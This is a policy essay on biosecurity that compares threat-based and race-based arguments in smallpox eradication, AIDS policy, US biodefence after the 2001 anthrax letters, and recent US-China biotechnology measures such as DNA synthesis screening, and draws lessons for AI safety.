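Governments can try to win a race by speeding up their own side, which helps the climate in the case of clean energy but may make AI more dangerous. They can also hold back the rival. A tariff on Chinese solar panels keeps useful equipment out of the United States, whereas a ban on selling chips to China may slow the AI development that safety advocates fear, if it doesn't provoke Beijing into trying harder. In 2025 Congress repealed much of the support for domestic clean energy and kept the barriers to Chinese products, which was bad for the climate. If Congress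 kept the chip controls and repealed the subsidies for American data centres, many AI safety advocates would welcome that. The more likely danger for them is that the government keeps both and drops the safety tests.

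## Biosecurity: biodefence, AIDS and the biotechnology race

Biosecurity means preventing dangerous disease outbreaks, whether they start naturally, by accident or through an attack. It resembles AI safety more closely than clean energy does, because one country's careless laboratory can harm people everywhere. Biosecurity advocates have used the threat of foreign enemies to argue their case since the Cold War, in two different ways.

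Advocates sometimes argue from a threat, such as an enemy attack or a disease that could cripple armies and topple governments. At other times they argue that a rival may get ahead in a race. Suppose a health agency wants money for a vaccine stockpile. If it argues from the threat of an attack, it needs enough doses for the population, however many China has. But if it argues that America must lead the world in vaccines, no number of doses is enough while China keeps adding to its own stockpile.

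The two arguments also support different levels of caution at home. Someone who fears an outbreak has reason to restrict dangerous research in American laboratories as well as Chinese ones, while someone who fears falling behind has reason to leave the American ones alone. Strictly speaking, only the argument from a race is competition framing, although either can be used to present a disease as a security threat.

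### How rivalry helped to end smallpox

In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, asked the World Health Organization (WHO) to rid the world of smallpox. The Soviet Union had just returned, after ten years away, to the WHO's annual assembly, held that year in Minneapolis. The historian Erez Manela, in *A Pox on Your Narrative* (2010), describes the proposal as both sensible and competitive. The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox at home but still had hundreds of imported cases a year, and a worldwide campaign would cost less than vaccinating everyone forever. The campaign would also win the Soviets credit in poor countries, where the United States was paying for a WHO campaign against malaria that had no role for them.

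At first the rivalry held the idea back. American delegates conspicuously failed to support it. The WHO adopted the goal in 1959 but gave the programme only $100,000 to $200,000 a year and five staff.

By 1965 the malaria campaign was failing because mosquitoes had become resistant to insecticide. American epidemiologists had decided that smallpox was a better target. The Vietnam War was also damaging America's reputation in countries that both superpowers were courting. President Johnson wanted a cheap and uncontroversial way to show goodwill, and that May he pledged to help end smallpox within a decade.

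His officials gave different reasons to different audiences. Abroad, they spoke of rising above the Cold War, but at home one of them set aside "soft-spoken questions of humanity and brotherhood" and called disease and poverty the "best breeding place for Communism". As Manela points out, anyone who accepted this argument could see the Soviets as contributing to their own defeat.

The WHO began a properly funded campaign against smallpox in 1967, when the disease was still killing about two million people a year. The Soviet Union supplied nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion doses of vaccine, and the United States provided much of the money. Donald Henderson, the American who ran the programme from Geneva, took care to credit the Soviets with the idea and to settle problems with the quality of their vaccine in private. Smallpox stopped spreading in 1977. By about 2009, eradication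 had saved an estimated 60 million lives, according to *A Pox on Smallpox* in Issues in Science and Technology.

This is the best result any appeal to rivalry has produced, and no later government can repeal it. It worked largely because the two sides were competing for the good opinion of other countries, which they could earn by giving more vaccine or money. Neither could get ahead by being careless. The WHO could also take the credit that neither superpower would have conceded to the other. Political leaders paid little attention after approving the programme, which left health officials free to cooperate.

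The United States and China could compete for a reputation for careful AI in the same way, if other governments rewarded whichever country tested its models better. But the American essays and campaigns calling for a lead in AI have mostly been about capability.

Even in this case, rivalry probably did harm. If two million deaths a year was typical of the period, each year of American reluctance may have led to about that many deaths. That estimate is probably too high, because a campaign launched in 1958 might have failed. The planners originally meant to vaccinate everyone, and succeeded only after they switched to finding outbreaks early and vaccinating the people nearby. Reinhardt, in *The End of a Global Pox*, treats the programme as an exercise of American power as well as a public health victory, and vaccinators in South Asia sometimes used force.

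The Soviet Union secretly went on developing smallpox as a weapon throughout the campaign against the disease. Cooperation evidently did not make the two governments trustworthy, but the campaign did not depend on trust, because each could see the vaccine arriving and the number of cases falling. An agreement to limit AI would be much harder to check.

### AIDS as a security threat

In July 2000 the United Nations Security Council passed Resolution 1308, its first on a health issue. The Council warned that the AIDS epidemic, if unchecked, "may pose a risk to stability and security", and encouraged governments to offer their peacekeepers testing and training. The argument appealed to a threat, but it involved no enemy and no race between countries.

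The heads of the UN's AIDS programme and of the Global Fund, which pays for treatment in poor countries, both described AIDS as an extraordinary threat to national security. *The National Security Implications of HIV/AIDS* (Feldbaum, Lee and Patel, 2006) explains that the two men intended to get more commitment from political leaders by appealing to national interests.

The same year, Stefan Elbe argued in *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* that such an appeal could bring attention and money. But it could also shift the response from civil society towards armies and intelligence agencies, which have the power to override the rights of infected people. Governments might treat soldiers and elites first, because they matter most to security, and help other countries only as far as their own interests required. Calling the illness an overwhelming threat would also undercut campaigners who were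 trying to get people to see it as a normal disease. Elbe concluded that securitization theory could not be used to decide whether the gains were worth these dangers, but that people who knew about the dangers could at least reduce them.

Feldbaum and colleagues also raised more practical worries. Armies were already keeping their infection rates secret, which made it harder to run prevention programmes for soldiers and the civilians around them. Donors might redirect money from the worst-affected countries to strategically important ones, such as Russia, India and China. A government might even decide that AIDS in an enemy's army was useful. They found the evidence for the threat weaker than the rhetoric suggested. Nobody had shown that AIDS made states collapse, and relatives were looking after most of the orphans whom security analysts expected to become radicals or criminals.

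President Bush's emergency plan for AIDS relief, known as PEPFAR, is a test of these fears. He announced it in January 2003, with $15 billion over five years, and called it "a work of mercy". The law that Congress passed that May mentioned weakened armies and political instability as well as deaths and orphans. But the money mostly went where the disease was. Of the first 15 countries to receive large sums, 12 were in Africa, where the epidemic was worst, and the others were Guyana, Haiti and Vietnam. Russia, India and China were not among them.

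Researchers disagree about how much the security argument contributed. Rushton doubts that Resolution 1308 ever made AIDS a security issue across the United Nations, where other ways of talking about it remained dominant. Harley Feldbaum's doctoral thesis, *The HIV-AIDS national security nexus* (2009), uses 27 interviews to argue that the link to security had a major and under-recognised influence. But evangelical Christians had also taken up the cause, and the annual price of treatment had fallen from over $10,000 per patient to a few hundred. The security argument probably helped to make AIDS a subject for presidents, but it is unlikely to have produced PEPFAR by itself.

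The programme outlasted the fear of collapsing states and survived changes of president in 2009, 2017 and 2021. By 2024 it was supporting treatment for roughly 20 million people, and the American government credits it with saving about 25 million lives. Its survival is what Pierson's work on policy feedback would predict, except that most of the beneficiaries could not vote in American elections.

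In January 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid. It soon allowed some treatment to resume, but many clinics closed and much of the prevention work stopped. That summer Congress refused a White House request to cancel $400 million of PEPFAR's funding. In September the State Department published an "America First" global health strategy, which held that such aid was justified if it made the United States safer, stronger and more prosperous. The department then began signing agreements under which African governments would gradually take over the costs. Congress kept most of the funding in place for 2026.

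Elbe had warned that an appeal to security would tie AIDS programmes to narrow national interests, and in 2025 that happened. But the advocates of 2000 can hardly be to blame, because the same administration cut aid for almost everything, including work nobody had ever called a matter of security. The case for PEPFAR also had the advantage of never having relied on one reason, so its defenders in 2025 could point to the patients who would die without their drugs as well as to stability in Africa.

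### Biodefence after the anthrax letters

In the speech where he announced PEPFAR, Bush also proposed Project BioShield, to protect Americans against biological and chemical weapons. In autumn 2001 somebody had posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and senators, killing five people and making 17 ill. The letters came so soon after the attacks of September 11 that arguments based on a threat became almost impossible to resist. The Senate passed BioShield in 2004 by 99 votes to 0.

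Drug companies have little reason to develop a treatment for a disease that almost nobody has. BioShield therefore set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy such treatments if companies could make them. The first large contract, worth $877.5 million, went to VaxGen, a small company, for a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen fell behind schedule, and the government cancelled the contract in 2006. That year Congress created BARDA, an agency to help companies through the earlier and riskier stages of development.

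#### What public health gained

BARDA was useful well beyond biodefence. In 2020 it put billions of dollars into Covid-19 vaccines. When mpox spread around the world two years later, the United States had a suitable vaccine because the government had paid for its development as a defence against smallpox. But officials had let about 20 million doses expire, and the national stockpile held only about 2,400 usable ones when the outbreak began. A government that stockpiles vaccine against an attack has to keep replacing expired doses, and the case for spending the money gets weaker with each year that passes without an attack.

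In 2002 the federal government also gave state and local health departments and hospitals about $1.1 billion to prepare for emergencies. They spent it on laboratories, staff and communications that help in natural outbreaks too. The main grant shrank by more than a quarter over the next two decades, before adjusting for inflation.

But fear of an attack also shifted public health work towards unlikely dangers. In December 2002 Bush announced a plan to vaccinate about half a million health workers against smallpox, which no longer existed outside laboratories. Fewer than 40,000 volunteered, and many local health departments complained that the campaign had taken staff from other work. BioShield could buy treatments only for dangers that the Department of Homeland Security judged a material threat to the country, a rule that excluded most ordinary diseases.

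In 2005 more than 700 microbiologists signed an open letter objecting to a similar shift in research. They compared the grants awarded by the government's infectious disease institute before and after 2001. Grants to study germs that officials considered likely weapons had risen from 33 to 497, while grants to study other disease-causing microbes had fallen by 27 percent. The directors of the institute and its parent agency replied that most of the biodefence money had not come out of other budgets. That may have been true, but researchers can apply for only so many grants, and the new money gave them a reason to change subject. This was a mild form of narrowing, because research moved towards the supposed threat without anyone declaring other diseases unimportant.

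#### Laboratories nobody was counting

Research on dangerous germs requires high-containment laboratories, and universities, companies and government agencies built many more of them after 2001. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, began investigating in 2007. It asked twelve federal agencies how many of these laboratories the country had. None of them knew, and none was responsible for tracking the total or assessing the combined risk.

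The GAO could count only the laboratories that had to register because they held germs on an official list. Among these, the number at the second-highest level of containment rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,495 in 2010. In 2013 the GAO reported that there was still no national plan for how many the country needed. Arguing from a threat should make it possible to say when a defence is large enough, but nobody had done the calculation.

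In 2008 the FBI identified the sender of the anthrax letters as Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. He had killed himself that July, before prosecutors could charge him, and the government closed the case in 2010. If the FBI was right, the attack that justified the expansion of biodefence came from inside the American biodefence programme, and the expansion gave many more people access to similar material.

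There are serious doubts about the conclusion. No court ever tested the evidence, and some of Ivins's colleagues never believed he was guilty. In 2011 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. The GAO later criticised the FBI's genetic and statistical methods. But none of this shows that a foreign enemy sent the letters, and whether or not Ivins was guilty, more laboratories mean more people handling dangerous germs, which raises the risk of an accident or a theft.

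Biodefence is therefore a warning about arguing from a threat, even when there is no race. Officials who feared an attack funded more of the work that could cause one. Anyone who argues that American laboratories must build dangerous AI to defend against it takes the same risk.

### Biotechnology becomes a race

In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had created three years earlier, extended the argument about a race with China to biotechnology. It warned that China was close to dominating the field, and that the United States might never catch up if China was first to reach a breakthrough comparable to ChatGPT. It asked the government to spend at least $15 billion over five years, and proposed speeding up American innovation and slowing China's. One of the commissioners was Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the earlier commission on AI.

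The biotechnology commission was also interested in safety, and in 2024 it had published a paper on the security of gene synthesis, in which companies make DNA from genetic sequences that customers send them. Almost all customers are doing ordinary research, but a few orders could help someone make a dangerous germ. Screening means checking both the sequence and the customer before filling an order.

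American companies began screening nucleic acid orders voluntarily in the 2000s, and the government published its first guidance, also voluntary, in 2010 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). By late 2026 screening had considerable support. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, counted 3 federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 since 2022.

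#### Measures against Chinese companies

The BIOSECURE Act is the best-known result of concern about Chinese biotechnology. It bars federal agencies from buying equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern", and from contracting with businesses that would use such equipment or services on government work. Its sponsors introduced it in early 2024, worried that Chinese companies were collecting Americans' genetic data and that American drugmakers depended on Chinese contractors, so their case rested partly on a threat and partly on a race. The House passed it by a large majority that September, but it did not reach the president. A revised version, which no longer named particular companies, became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence act.

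On June 8, 2026, the Pentagon listed WuXi AppTec, a large Chinese company that develops and makes drugs for other companies, as a Chinese military company, which automatically brought it under the BIOSECURE Act. WuXi AppTec called the decision "mistaken and baseless" and promised to fight it, according to Serebrov in *Wuxi Apptec insists it’s ‘not a Chinese military company’*.

The same defence act contained the COINS Act, which restricts American investment in sensitive Chinese industries. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed adding biotechnology to those industries. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the proposal as a step towards researching, developing and making medicines in America (Select Committee on the CCP, *New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains*, 2026). The proposal does not cover deals in which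 large drug companies license medicines from China (Liu, *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions*, 2026). Two senators, one from each party, had already introduced another bill on biotechnology investment in August (Bergeson, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Prevent “Offshoring Biotech Industry to Communist China”*, 2026).

Later in October the administration banned imports from BGI Group, a Chinese company known for gene sequencing, and two companies it controls. The administration cited forced labour in Xinjiang, which BGI denies. But Tang (2026) notes in *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations* that the ban came as biotechnology was becoming another area of competition between the United States and China.

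#### The order of May 2025

On May 5, 2025, a month after the commission's report, President Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that took a different approach. It paused federal funding for experiments that could make germs more dangerous until officials had written stricter rules. It also ended American funding for such work in China and other "countries of concern". Many of Trump's officials believed that Covid had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan and that American money had supported risky research there.

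That belief made them suspicious of Chinese laboratories, but the order restricted American ones as well. The president talked constantly about winning technological races, yet he was willing to slow American scientists in a field where his own party thought China was catching up. The order still promised to keep driving American leadership in biotechnology, and it treated dangerous experiments as a small and separate part of the field. They are easier to separate in biology than in AI, where the most dangerous models are often the most profitable.

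Trump's order also gave officials 90 days to revise or replace a 2024 Biden policy on DNA screening, which would have required scientists with federal funding to buy DNA only from companies that screen, starting in April 2025. The order also sought a way to cover research without federal funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that this includes about a quarter of American research on human germs. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for screening.

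The replacement came out on November 5, 2026, fifteen months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, finds it considerably stronger than Biden's version. NIST, the federal standards agency, will check that screening systems work instead of relying on a company's assurance. Desktop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory will have to block unapproved jobs. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

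But like the earlier policy, it covers only people who take federal research money. It will not take full effect until October 2027, NIST's part depends on available funds, and a future president can change it.

### Which measures became law

| Measure | Whom it restricts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BIOSECURE Act | Federal agencies and contractors that use listed foreign companies | Law since December 2025 |
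| COINS Act | Americans investing in sensitive Chinese industries | Law since December 2025, with rules on biotechnology proposed |
| Ban on BGI's products | Importers | In force since October 2026 |
| DNA screening policy | Buyers with federal life-science funding, and their suppliers | Executive policy, in full force from October 2027 |
| Screening bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | DNA suppliers, whoever their customers are | Not law |

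Congress has passed the main measures against Chinese companies but no general rule on gene synthesis screening. Members had introduced bills on gene synthesis in July 2023, several months before BIOSECURE, so a late start doesn't explain the difference. Business opposition doesn't explain it either. Large American DNA companies have endorsed a law that would cover the whole market, because they now compete with firms that save money by not screening.

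Mehta and Hopkins blame the lack of a screening law on gridlock in Congress and quarrels over which committee or agency should be in charge. Congress passed BIOSECURE despite the same gridlock by adding it to the defence act, the usual vehicle for measures against China. It could have added a screening requirement the same way. Its failure to do so is some evidence of narrowing, since a restriction on Chinese companies got into the act more easily than a safety rule for everyone. The evidence is weak, though, because the early screening bills were less ambitious and Congress had no bipartisan bill requiring private companies to screen until January 2026.

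The bill's sponsors, Amy Klobuchar and Tom Cotton, also count against the idea that rivalry with China crowds out safety. Klobuchar is a Minnesota Democrat, but Cotton is an Arkansas Republican and one of the Senate's fiercest critics of China, and their bill would impose obligations on American companies. Hawks fear biological weapons as much as health experts do, so they have no reason to exempt American companies that might unknowingly supply an attacker.

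Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again. NTI hopes for a single combined law early in the next Congress. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), Joshua Monrad and two colleagues at Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity group, set a target of having more than 80 percent of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030. States have also taken limited steps. California has had a statute on gene synthesis purchases by its public universities since 2022, and Alex Bores introduced a screening bill in New York in January 2025, before sponsoring the state's AI safety law.

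Some advocates of screening also appeal to competition. Mehta and Hopkins point out that nearly all the companies selling screening services are American, and suggest that strict American rules could create an export industry. They also think these rules could spread abroad without a treaty. The United States buys perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA, so foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell there.

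Such an incentive would matter most in China, the largest market with no national guidance on screening. Its biggest suppliers, including BGI, have nonetheless joined an international industry group and said they follow its screening standards. Mehta and Hopkins worry that mistrust between China and the United States already discourages companies from warning each other about suspicious customers. The measures against Chinese firms may now weaken the commercial incentive as well, since BGI can no longer lose American sales by ceasing to screen. It may still continue screening to reassure buyers elsewhere.
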